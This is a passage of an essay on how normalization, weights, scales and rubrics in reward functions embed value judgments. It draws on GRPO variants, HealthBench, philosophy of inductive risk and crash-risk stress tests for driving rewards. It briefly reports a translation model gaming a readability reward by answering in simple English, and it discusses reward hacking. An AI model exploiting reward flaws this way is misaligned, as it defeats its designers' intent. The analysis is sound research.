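GDPO breaks the tie because dividing a reward by its standard deviation σₖ also divides its weight. Apart from a constant, the advantage is

Σ (wₖ/σₖ)·rₖ,

so the effective weight of reward k is wₖ/σₖ. In the example, correctness has a standard deviation of 0.33 and format one of 0.5. With equal declared weights, correctness therefore counts 1.5 times as much as format.

The ratio depends on the prompt. If four answers to the next prompt are correct and only one is well formatted, format counts 1.5 times as much as correctness. The ratio also changes over training. When half the answers in a group of 64 are well formatted, the effective weight of format is 2. When 63 of them are, the weight is 8, and the one badly formatted answer gets a heavy penalty. Once all 64 are well formatted, format has no influence on that prompt. The z-scored crash penalty for cars also grew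 as crashes became rarer.

A penalty that grows as failures become rare may be useful for a requirement that must never fail, but it is less useful when the remaining differences are noise. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers and two rewards. The model has nearly mastered one of the rewards, so its scores on that reward differ from their average by only about 0.05. Normalizing turns these differences into advantages of up to 1.41, close to the 1.73 that a real improvement receives on the other reward, and the wrong answer ranks highest.

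In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) had already proposed normalizing each reward before adding them, for the opposite reason. Their first theorem shows that when rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the GRPO advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed reward. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the second dominates. Normalizing each reward separately makes both correlations 0.71. They conclude that all rewards then contribute evenly and nobody needs to tune their scales by hand.

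The rewards contribute equally only if they are uncorrelated or all equally correlated. Suppose a developer has three rewards, and two of them measure helpfulness under different names. By the paper's second theorem, the two helpfulness rewards each have a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage, while the third has a correlation of 0.45. Splitting helpfulness into two overlapping scores doubles its influence, much as duplicating a feature weakens a penalty on large weights.

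Making every reward contribute equally is also a choice about how to trade them off. Under MO-GRPO, multiplying a reward by ten changes nothing. If a developer scores correctness from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1 to make correctness matter more, the wider range has no effect. As with speed and jerk, there is no moral reason to give correctness and format equal influence. The developer can add weights after normalizing, but then has to decide how much one standard deviation of each reward is worth on prompts they have never seen.

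Engineers who normalize rewards often see it as a way to make their chosen weights work as intended. In *FlowTTS-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) train a speech generator on similarity to a speaker's voice, intelligibility and sound quality. They observe that these scores have different spreads, so a plain weighted sum does not give each reward its intended share of the advantage. They divide each score by its standard deviation over the whole batch, which at least makes the tradeoffs between rewards the same for every prompt in the batch. *C-MORAL* (2026), which uses GDPO to design molecules, sets every weight to 1 by default, so the spreads alone determine the tradeoffs.

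In TRL, a widely used training library, a single setting determines whether rewards are normalized before or after they are summed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows it as "normalize_then_sum", with weights of 1.0 for correctness and 0.5 for format. If the library sums first, correctness counts twice as much as format. If it normalizes first, and four of eight answers are correct but only one is well formatted, correctness counts only 1.3 times as much. Readers therefore need to know the setting as well as the weights to tell how much each reward counts.

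### Translation and tool use

Ichihara and colleagues tested the two orders on translation from English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy, and the other measured readability with a formula designed for Japanese text. Readability scores varied more, so they dominated under GRPO. A small Llama model trained this way eventually answered in simple English, which scored 0.99 out of 1 on the readability formula. On test data, an AI judge preferred this model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the model trained with MO-GRPO.

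GRPO did less badly with two other base models, whose trained versions beat the untrained ones 66% and 53% of the time, but MO-GRPO did better with both. The result is good evidence that a reward with a large spread can dominate training. It is weaker evidence for giving rewards equal influence, because the readability formula fails on non-Japanese text, and giving it a lower weight or checking for Japanese characters might have worked just as well.

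Liu, Dong and colleagues trained models to call external tools, such as a search function. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names and parameters matched a reference, and the format reward was 0 or 1. The table shows averages over five training runs for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
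| GRPO on the sum | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's lead over GRPO shrank to 1.7 points of accuracy and 0.6 points of format.

The 0% is the most striking result because removing the division is half of what Dr. GRPO recommends. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute it to unstable training, but the scales of the two rewards may explain it. Suppose four answers to one prompt are equally correct and only one is well formatted. With the division, that answer gets an advantage of 1.73. For another prompt, all four answers have the same format, but one scores 3 for correctness and the others score −3. The correct answer also gets 1.73. Without the division, the two advantages are 0.75 and 4.5, so the second prompt has six times as much influence on the update. Prompts whose answers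 differ only in format then have little influence, and the model may learn to call the right tools in the wrong format. In that case, the division was compensating for the designer's choice of a range of 6 for one reward and 1 for the other.

### Paying for short answers

The same team also trained models on competition mathematics with two rewards, 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length limit is much easier to meet. Within about 100 training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model met it almost every time, but its correctness fell before later recovering.

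The researchers then tried to prioritize correctness in a 7-billion-parameter model by lowering the weight on length. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points with either method. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the length limit. They conclude that weights do not reliably set priorities when one goal is much easier than another.

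Some of this follows from how GRPO calculates advantages. If every answer to a hard problem is wrong, only the length reward varies within the group. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then cancels the weight on length, so a weight of 0.01 gives the same advantages as a weight of 1. It is unclear how often this happened, because the researchers used a sampling method that can discard groups with too little variation.

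Awarding the point for length only if the answer is also correct worked better. Under the original rule, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both score 1, so the model can make up for a wrong answer by keeping it short. Under the new rule, the short wrong answer scores 0. The table shows the results on the AIME.

| Length reward | Method | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
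| None (before training) | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only for correct short answers | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Only for correct short answers | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the original rule, training made the model less accurate on these problems than it had been before training. With the new rule and GDPO, training made it more accurate than before, but also produced more long answers. The weight on length also began to have the expected effect, as lowering it steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

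Under the conditional rule, a wrong answer gains nothing from being short, which is a strong judgment about what is worth having. That suits a benchmark, where a wrong answer is worthless at any length. But someone who pays for every token, or waits for each answer, would rather get a wrong answer after 300 tokens than after 30,000. The rule also gives the model no incentive to stop early on problems it cannot solve, which may be why most of the extra length appears on the hardest test.

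Adding a third reward had similarly mixed effects. Liu, Dong and colleagues added a point on programming problems for code that runs without errors. On one benchmark, the share of programs with such errors fell from 13.2% to 2.5% under GDPO. The average share of tests passed stayed at about 66%, and overlong answers rose from 14.3% to 15.8%.

### Weights that follow progress

Several methods from 2026 change the weights automatically during training, on the theory that a model should work on what it has not yet learned. A method by He and colleagues weights each reward by its coefficient of variation over the whole batch, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The weight falls as a reward becomes uniformly high. If the spread within a group is similar to the spread in the batch, combining this method with GDPO roughly cancels the standard deviation, so a reward's effective weight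 is inversely proportional to its average score.

The coefficient of variation depends on where the reward scale places zero. If half the answers earn 1 and half earn 0, it is 1. If the designer scores the same answers 2 and 1, it falls to one third. Adding a positive constant to a reward doesn't affect GRPO or GDPO, but here it cuts the reward's weight relative to the others. He et al. acknowledge the problem and shift each reward so that its lowest possible value is near zero. In their tool-calling tests, adding the method to GRPO or GDPO improved accuracy by 0.1 to 1 percentage point.

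*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lowers a reward's weight as its average approaches its upper limit. It multiplies the weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the average reward as a fraction of its range. With γ = 0.75, a format reward that averages 0.95 has its weight multiplied by 0.11, and a correctness reward that averages 0.4 has its weight multiplied by 0.68. This raises the weight of correctness relative to format about sixfold, in addition to the effect of any difference in spread.

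They compared methods on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with rewards for correctness and brevity. Accuracy is the average over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| Coefficient of variation (He and colleagues) | 47.4% | 855 |
| Distance from the upper limit, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

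Three other recent methods scored between 39.5% and 45.3%, with average lengths of 478 to 574 tokens. Plain GRPO did worst, but its reward had extra terms, so that comparison is not fair.

Every method except the last left the model less accurate than before training. The methods that allowed longer answers also tended to be more accurate, so much of the difference between them comes from how much accuracy they give up for brevity. The fair comparison is between the last two rows, where lengths are equal and the accuracy gap is 2.5 points, not much larger than the variation between training runs. The exponent γ controls the same tradeoff. Raising it from 0.25 to 1 increased the average correctness reward from 0.476 to 0.540 and lowered the length reward from 0.986 to 0.899.

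Reducing the weight of a nearly satisfied reward assumes that the last few percent matter less than progress elsewhere. This is usually true for format. But if a reward checks for dangerous medical advice and 98% of answers pass, the formula multiplies its weight by 0.05, and the remaining 2% may be the failures that matter most. Wang, Chen and colleagues note that their method does not guarantee that the model keeps what it has already learned.

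Developers can also fix the scale of the updates without changing the tradeoff between rewards. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) adds up the rewards with their declared weights, subtracts the mean, and divides by a number based on the correlations between the rewards. The divisor is the same for every answer in the group, so the exchange rates between rewards stay as the developer chose them. On four programming benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 51.5% of problems on average, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the lead over GRPO was less than one percentage point.

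If this result holds up, developers can get better training without equalizing their rewards, but they have to justify the weights they choose. Hu and colleagues set seven weights by hand, including 0.60 for passing all tests, 0.30 for structural similarity to a reference solution and 0.20 for speed. A program that fails its tests can still receive the full 0.30 for resembling the reference, while one that passes and runs fast but takes an original approach loses much of that 0.30.

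### Rubric rewards

For open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, a program cannot check whether an answer is correct. Developers increasingly have another language model grade the answer against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. For OpenAI's 2025 benchmark HealthBench, for example, physicians wrote criteria for each of 5,000 conversations and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the largest total it could have earned. The points explicitly set how much each criterion counts relative to the others. If urging a patient to seek emergency care is worth 10 points and explaining the likely cause is worth 5, two such explanations make up for one missing warning.

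*Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues (2025), uses rubrics for training. A language model writes the criteria, guided by reference answers, and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers convert the labels into numerical weights and divide the weighted sum by the total weight. They also tried giving a grader the whole rubric and asking for one score, which leaves the tradeoffs between criteria to the grader.

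Dividing a rubric score by the total possible points has no effect under GRPO if the rubric is the only reward. The scores of all answers to a prompt are divided by the same number, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels it. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the total matters. A criterion worth 5 points moves the score by 0.5 if the rubric has 10 points in total, but by 0.1 if it has 50, so each criterion counts for less in a more thorough rubric. The same happens under GRPO if the developer adds another reward, such as one for brevity, before normalizing.

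Where the score is clipped also matters. HealthBench clips the average over all conversations to the range from 0 to 1, so a harmful answer in one conversation can still lower it. A developer who instead clips each answer's total at zero during training erases the differences between negative totals, as with the walking robots. If all eight answers to a prompt have negative totals, every advantage is zero, and the model does not learn which answer was least harmful.

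GDPO would treat each criterion as a separate reward, which can reverse the ranking implied by the physicians' points. Suppose a criterion for the correct dose is worth 10 points and four of eight answers meet it, while a criterion for a polite tone is worth 7 points and only one answer meets it. Dividing by the standard deviations gives the dose an effective weight of 20 and politeness a weight of 21. The physicians' ranking would then hold on some prompts and not on others, depending on what the model wrote.

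Some recent systems use much coarser rubrics. To train a model to summarize Reddit posts, He and colleagues had a Gemini model rate each summary from 0 to 10 for both quality and conciseness. In the baseline with equal weights, a one-point gain in conciseness makes up for a one-point loss in quality. The same grader scored the final test, so an improved total shows that the model learned to satisfy the grader, but not whether readers would accept that exchange. Ye and colleagues average a language model's ratings of clarity, fluency and coherence, but set the result to zero if a caption's length is too far from that of a reference caption. A clear, fluent caption just outside the length limits gets the same language score as an unintelligible one.

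## Value judgment: whether the term applies to these choices

The physicians who assigned points to HealthBench criteria knew they were deciding how much each piece of advice should count. An engineer who later divides each reward by its standard deviation probably has no such decision in mind, yet the division can reverse the physicians' ranking. The case for calling the engineer's choice a value judgment can be put in four steps:

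1. The choice changes which outcomes the trained system prefers.
2. The available data do not settle which option is right.
3. The options serve different interests or ideals.
4. Therefore, justifying the choice requires a judgment of value.

If the facts leave several options open, they can't justify picking one of them. If the options favor different people, anyone justifying the choice has to say how much each person's interests count. A designer could flip a coin or copy a default, but defending that procedure also takes a reason, such as that the difference is too small to matter to anyone.

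The argument applies to some design choices and not to others.

| Choice | Changes what the system prefers? | Do the data leave it open? | Do the options serve different interests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in km/h instead of m/s, with no penalty on weights | No | – | – |
| Length scale for one passenger's reward, with plentiful comparisons | Yes | No | – |
| Small constant that prevents division by zero | Slightly | Yes | Usually not |
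| Fixed collision weight | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a feature's units change, the learned weights adjust to compensate and the car drives the same way, unless the learner penalizes large weights and has little data. In that case, the same line of code can raise the question of whose tradeoffs the car should follow. Whether a scaling choice is a value judgment therefore depends on the setting as well as on the type of choice.

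The length scale affects the car's learned preferences, but if the passenger has made many comparisons, the designer can choose it on factual grounds, at least within the range of speeds compared.

Programs that divide by a standard deviation usually add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. Nobody has a stake in whether the constant is 0.0001 or 0.000001 when the standard deviation is 0.3. But suppose a developer normalizes a safety score separately, and its standard deviation within a group of answers is only 0.001. A constant of 0.0001 leaves the score with 91% of the influence it would have without the constant, while a constant of 0.01 leaves it with 9%, so the people the score protects have a stake in the choice.

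The collision weight that Huang and colleagues fixed at −10 meets all three conditions if a car uses it to plan its driving. A planner that maximizes expected reward would accept a 1% chance of a full collision for a gain of just over 0.1 in the rest of the reward. At −100, it would accept only a 0.1% chance for the same gain. Recorded driving provides little evidence for choosing between the two weights. If a driver chooses 35 times between a safe trajectory and a collision with otherwise equal reward, and always picks the safe one, that record is less than 0.2% more probable under −100 than under −10. The two weights also benefit different people, since a passenger in a hurry gains from the lower penalty while a pedestrian bears much of the added risk.

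### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science have debated a similar question since the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient requires more confidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

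Rudner considered other arguments for the same conclusion too weak, including the argument that scientists use values to choose their research problems. Opponents can answer that this choice comes before the science and doesn't affect its methods. In reward learning, the algorithm uses the designer's choice of features and divisors at every step, so these choices are closer to Rudner's standard of evidence than to the choice of a topic, even though the designer makes them before learning begins.

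Carl Hempel later used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that this risk also arises earlier, when scientists choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Her main example is a 1978 study of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Three evaluations of the same liver slides produced different tumor counts. In the last one, seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities and decided by majority vote. Counting borderline cases as tumors risks needlessly strict regulation, while counting them as harmless puts public health at risk.

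The dioxin studies also involved a choice that resembles clipping. Some scientists assumed a threshold dose below which dioxin causes no cancer, while others assumed that the risk falls steadily toward zero with the dose. With 50 rats in each group, the study could not detect a one-percentage-point increase in cancer, so it couldn't show which assumption was correct. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

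Douglas accepts that some choices need no such weighing. If a scientist has almost no chance of being wrong, the consequences of error hardly matter. And in some fields, such as research on the coherence of atom beams, it is hard to see how an error could affect anyone outside the field. Choosing the length scale when data are plentiful resembles the first case, and choosing the numerical constant resembles the second.

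### Whether a designer can leave the decision to others

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agrees that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgment, and concludes that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. They should assign probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Suppose a scientist tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. The batch might be safe enough for a pet monkey but not for a child, so no single verdict can serve both the veterinarian and the physician. If the scientist instead reports the probability that the batch is free of live virus, each can decide whether to use it.

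People also use reward functions for more than one purpose. Huang and colleagues evaluated a collision weight of −10 on predicting what recorded drivers would do next. That weight may be fine for prediction but much too small for controlling a car.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, and objected that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but conceded that the objection was serious. The proposal also requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports hypotheses, and it fits poorly with ordinary science, where textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability. In a footnote, Jeffrey added that the problem may arise again at a deeper level, because the philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that choosing a rule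 for turning evidence into degrees of confirmation is a practical decision.

A designer could follow Jeffrey's advice by providing a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single reward function. Bayesian methods, including the Gaussian processes described earlier, already produce such distributions. A company could then leave the final choice to a regulator, a city or the car's owner.

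For the collision weight, however, the distribution would mostly reflect what the designer assumed at the start. If the designer considers −10 and −100 equally likely before seeing any data, the 35 crash-free choices raise the probability of −100 only from 50% to 50.04%. A regulator would therefore be mistaken to read the distribution as a finding about drivers.

Someone also has to decide how the car should act while the reward is uncertain. A maneuver might gain 0.15 in reward for progress but have a 0.2% chance of a full collision. If the car averages the two penalties, the expected loss is 0.2% of 55, or 0.11, so it goes ahead. If it plans for the larger penalty, the expected loss is 0.2, so it waits. Jeffrey discusses a similar contrast between maximizing expected value and minimizing the worst possible risk. He regards the cautious rule as too extreme for general use but sensible in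 some situations, and says there is no account of which situations those are.

The distribution also leaves out any reward function that the designer's setup excludes. If the setup caps jerk, for example, every reward function in the distribution has the same cap, so no regulator can choose one without it. Similarly, Douglas argues that the public officials who are supposed to weigh the consequences often never see the decisions scientists make in classifying data or choosing methods, so the scientists have to consider those consequences themselves. She adds that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative, and that scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable effects of their errors.

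In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele also defends Rudner's conclusion as it applies to scientists who advise policymakers. She argues that they must make value judgments for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. A designer faces a stricter version of this constraint, because a car's software eventually needs a definite rule.

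Jeffrey's proposal still has practical value for weights. If a designer trains one planner on a range of weights, as some driving researchers do, an operator can set the exchange rates later. The operator then makes some of the value judgments, but the designer still makes those about the feature list, the caps and the range of weights used in training.

### Claims that mix fact and value

Inductive risk concerns mistakes about facts, and some mistakes in reward learning are of this kind, such as misjudging how much speed a particular driver would give up for a smoother ride. But a designer who knew every recorded driver's trade-offs exactly would still have to decide whether the car should make the same ones.

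In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova defines a "mixed claim" as an empirical claim about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgment. Such a claim depends on values even when the evidence is complete. For example, to test whether long commutes go with lower well-being, researchers have to measure the association and also decide whether well-being means pleasant feelings, satisfaction with life or good functioning. That decision can change the finding. Economists have found that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being, so whether economic growth promotes well-being depends on the definition.

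"This planner drives better than that one" is also a mixed claim, because the definition of good driving involves a value judgment. In the benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues, swapping the weights on comfort and lane alignment would change which of two planners scores higher, even with every measurement the same.

Alexandrova argues that researchers can't avoid the value judgment by making a claim conditional, such as "if good driving means a high score on this benchmark, then this planner drives better," because they still have to choose which definitions to study. Such choices recur throughout a project, so a scientist can't simply get a definition from a philosopher at the start. Scientists who know the facts also often have useful knowledge about the values. For example, developmental psychologists consider attachment important to a child's well-being partly because they know what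 institutional care does to orphans.

Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, replies that the conditional version can work. Scientists could use the definition most people in a community hold, or report how many people hold each one. They might study a definition because nobody has studied it yet, which is a scientific reason rather than a moral one. Peters also argues that defining a concept may not be part of science, in which case the research that follows can remain free of values. The people who choose the definitions can still draw on scientists' knowledge by consulting them.

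Peters's reply is persuasive for a researcher who only reports benchmark scores. It doesn't help a designer who puts a reward function into a car, because the car has to act on one definition of good driving. Peters also accepts that the definitions depend on value judgments and disputes only whether this makes the science value-laden. Whether defining good driving is part of the science or comes before it makes little difference to the designer.

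A choice can be a value judgment without being arbitrary. Alexandrova describes how the UK's Office for National Statistics consulted the public between 2010 and 2012 on how to measure national well-being. The office published a proposed list of measures and asked whether anything was missing and whether the balance between subjective and objective measures was right. The final measure included happiness and life satisfaction as well as life expectancy and education. Alexandrova considers the consultation a reasonable, though imperfect, test of the values behind a measure.

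### The objection that predictive accuracy decides

Engineers often choose a normalizer or a curve by checking which one best predicts held-out data. This works well when the goal is prediction and the candidates clearly differ in accuracy. For example, it can determine which length scale to use.

Predictive accuracy is no basis for choosing between rewards that predict equally well but imply different exchange rates, as in the earlier example with different units. It also doesn't show that the predicted behavior is worth copying. In the highway model, when the weights were personalized, the feature that protects following drivers barely improved predictions.

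Accuracy also depends on the cases used to measure it, and choosing those cases can involve values. If a test set contains almost no cyclists, for example, a reward function that ignores them loses almost no accuracy. *Making Intelligence* (2022) argues that decisions about machine-learning benchmarks depend on ethical values in at least three areas: the selection of tasks, the standards for a valid measurement, and path dependence, where earlier choices shape later ones. It advises researchers not to treat benchmark results as value-neutral indicators of performance.

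### The objection that designers tune until behavior looks right

A practical engineer might say that no single divisor or weight matters much, because designers watch the trained system and adjust the reward until it behaves well. Such adjustment is common. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert reinforcement learning practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

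The researchers then watched 30 people with training or research experience in the field design a reward for a small grid world. An agent has to find food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings. They had an hour, and those with the ten best agents earned a bonus.

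| Finding | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Tried at least two reward functions (4.1 on average) | 93% |
| Added rewards beyond the goal itself, although any of the algorithms could learn without them | 97% |
| Set the numbers by ranking how good each state is | 83% |
| Submitted a reward that was correct in the easier layouts | 83% |
| Submitted a reward that was correct in every layout | 47% |

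One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best strategy under these rewards is to stay at the water forever, even though the ranking looks sensible. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, the food is nine steps from the water. The agent earns 0.3 per step while it waits at the water and 1 per step while it eats. It becomes thirsty after about ten steps on average, so a trip to the food gains at most about 7 points. Walking back hungry and thirsty loses 1.3 points per step compared with waiting, or 11.7 in total.

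Trying more rewards did not reliably lead to better ones. Of the 22 participants who tried several and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had tried another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting a reward to an algorithm. In a separate experiment with 5,196 reward functions, lowering the discount factor (the weight the agent gives to future rewards) from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking of the reward functions (correlation 0.07).

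The study covers a single toy task, and seven of the participants were undergraduates, so the percentages may not apply to professional teams. It also measures mistakes, not value judgments, because everyone had the same goal and the researchers could check the results against it. It does show that tuning can fail even when the goal is clear and the reward consists of only four numbers.

On a real road there is no agreed score, so whoever watches the car has to decide what looks right. That decision involves the same tradeoffs between speed, comfort and risk. Tuning by eye makes some of these tradeoffs easier to see, which is an advantage over adjusting a divisor without looking at the effects. But an engineer who watches a hundred drives without a near miss learns very little about how the car trades progress against the risk of a collision.

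### Choices that nobody noticed

Calling a choice a judgment sounds odd if the person who made it didn't think about it. Many engineers who use a width of 0.25 for a walking robot's velocity reward probably copied it from earlier code, and may never have asked how it weights large errors relative to small ones.

The four-step argument concerns what would justify the choice, and doesn't assume that anyone thought about it. Rudner similarly treats the claim that scientists make value judgments as an analysis of what their method requires, and says that only psychology and sociology can establish what goes through their minds. He also warns against making these decisions "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly," so he assumes that people can make them without noticing. Alexandrova likewise counts a scientist who follows an inherited procedure as implicitly committed to its values.

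Readers who find "judgment" misleading here could say "value-laden choice" instead. The difference matters for blame, since an engineer who copied a default is less responsible than one who knowingly favored passengers over pedestrians. The people affected by the robot or the car face the same tradeoff in both cases.

### What "hidden" means, and how the charge differs from bias and reward hacking

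A value judgment in a reward function is hidden if someone who knows the stated goals, the feature names and the weights still can't tell which tradeoffs it favors or excludes. It can be hidden in this sense even when the code is public. For example, the collision weight of −10 is published, but its effect depends on the normalizer. If the largest collision count in the dataset doubled, the penalty for any given collision would halve, even though the weight stayed the same.

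Alexandrova describes two dangers. Researchers may fail to notice the values in their methods ("inattention"), or they may apply values that the people under study have good reason to reject ("imposition"). Making a judgment visible deals with inattention but not necessarily with imposition, because passengers may know exactly how a car trades speed for comfort and still object to the trade-off.

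When a network learns its own features, even someone who inspects the model can miss a judgment in them. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) gives an example from psychiatry. Psychiatrists can help choose features of a brain scan, such as cortical thickness, and explain the choice by the standards of their field. When a network constructs the features, it is hard to tell whether they reflect any such standards.

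Statistical bias is a different problem. An estimate is biased if it differs systematically from the true value, as when a penalty on large weights makes a driver's aversion to crashes look weaker than it is. A better estimate of what the driver wants would correct this. But better estimates would not help if the drivers themselves gave too little weight to cyclists, because a reward that reproduced every driver's tradeoffs without bias would do the same.

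A value judgment also differs from reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in the reward to do something its designer did not want. People can object to a value judgment even if the system does exactly what its designer wanted. For example, users who pay by the token could object to a rule that rewards brevity only in correct answers.

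## Stress tests for features, scales and normalizers

Simple arithmetic can expose some of the judgments hidden in a reward function. If almost everyone would prefer one trajectory to another, we can calculate each one's total reward from the formula and check whether the preferred one scores higher. Knox and colleagues did this for published driving rewards. They reviewed 19 publications on training cars by reinforcement learning and studied ten in detail, writing to the researchers when a paper left something out. They could estimate the totals needed for the comparison in nine of the ten.

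Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher total. The reward published with the CARLA simulator gives 1 point for each meter of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for complete damage to the car, which 0.02 millimeters of progress would offset. On a 1-kilometer route, the crash scores about 501 and the parked car scores 0. Knox and colleagues list damage on a scale from 0 to 1, but such a small weight would make more sense for a measure with values in the hundreds of thousands, so a mismatch of units may explain it.

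The same test can reveal a poor response curve. Suppose the reward for progress is proportional to the share of the route covered. A ride service that always drops people off halfway then gets the same average reward as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the others before they start. Knox and colleagues would rather commute with the second service.

This test needs only the full reward formula, the rules for ending an episode, and two trajectories whose ranking people agree on. It finds gross errors, but a reward that passes can still get every disputed tradeoff wrong.

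### How much crash risk a reward accepts

Two of the nine rewards ranked the parked car above the crash. To find out how much risk they accept, Knox and colleagues compared staying parked with a gamble in which the car completes its drive with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. If G is the total reward of a trajectory, the two options are equally good when

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash).

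Solving for p gives the indifference point:

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash)).

If the chance of success is higher than this, driving has the higher expected reward. At the indifference point, the car completes p/(1 − p) drives for every crash. The drive that ends in a crash covers half the route, so the car travels p/(1 − p) + 0.5 route lengths per crash.

One of the two rewards is for crossing intersections. It gives 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds and covers 20 meters. A successful crossing then totals 0.8, a crash −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second time limit −1. Trying to cross and waiting have the same expected reward when the probability of crossing successfully is 9.1/10.9, or 0.835. That is about five successful crossings per crash, or one collision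 every 0.11 kilometers.

The result also depends on the time limit, which a list of weights would not show. Some training scenarios allow 60 seconds, so waiting loses 3 points instead of 1. If a crossing still takes 4 seconds, a collision every 0.05 kilometers is now acceptable under the same weights.

Under the most cautious of the nine rewards, a collision about every kilometer is acceptable. That is 2,000 times the rate Knox and colleagues estimate for legally drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. The intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10 to match those drivers' rate. The estimates rest on assumed speeds and route lengths, but the gap is too large for errors in those assumptions to explain. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

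A car trained with a realistically heavy crash penalty may learn to stay parked, because a beginner crashes often. Knox and colleagues respond that this problem depends on how well the car currently drives, while the reward is supposed to describe the task and shouldn't change with the learner's skill. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves, but they tested neither idea. Even if training needs a light penalty, a designer can still use the full one to decide whether the finished car is safe enough.

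The indifference test needs an outside standard of acceptable risk, such as accident statistics. Money is another possible standard, and Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every feature in monetary terms. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020. The test catches collision penalties that are far too small, but it treats all collisions alike and doesn't check the tradeoffs between other features, such as speed and jerk.

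Knox and colleagues propose checking for six more problems: rewards that encourage a way of driving instead of an outcome, loopholes that trained cars exploit, missing features, redundant features, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions. At least 13 of the 19 publications used rewards for ways of driving, such as staying in the center of the lane. Redundant features can count one harm twice. For example, penalties for collisions and for repair costs both include damage to the car itself.

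### Changing one choice and refitting

A designer who has the training data can also test each choice directly by changing it, refitting the weights and converting them to exchange rates in physical units. The simplest test is to multiply each feature by 2 in one run and by one-half in another. If the exchange rates change, the designer's units determine part of the result. Otherwise, the data determine the rates.

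The table below applies this to the speed-and-jerk example, using illustrative numbers. When two rides differ only in speed, by 3 m/s, a passenger chooses the faster one 75% of the time. When they differ only in jerk, 2 against 4 m/s³, the passenger chooses the smoother one 75% of the time. The two differences are therefore worth the same to the passenger, so 1 m/s³ of jerk offsets 1.5 m/s of speed. The learner uses the Bradley-Terry formula with an L2 penalty of 0.05 times the sum of squared stored weights. At first it divides each feature by its range, which is 30 m/s for speed and 6 m/s³ for jerk.

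| Change | Speed that offsets 1 m/s³ of jerk, with 20 answers of each kind | With 2,000 answers of each kind |
|---|---|---|
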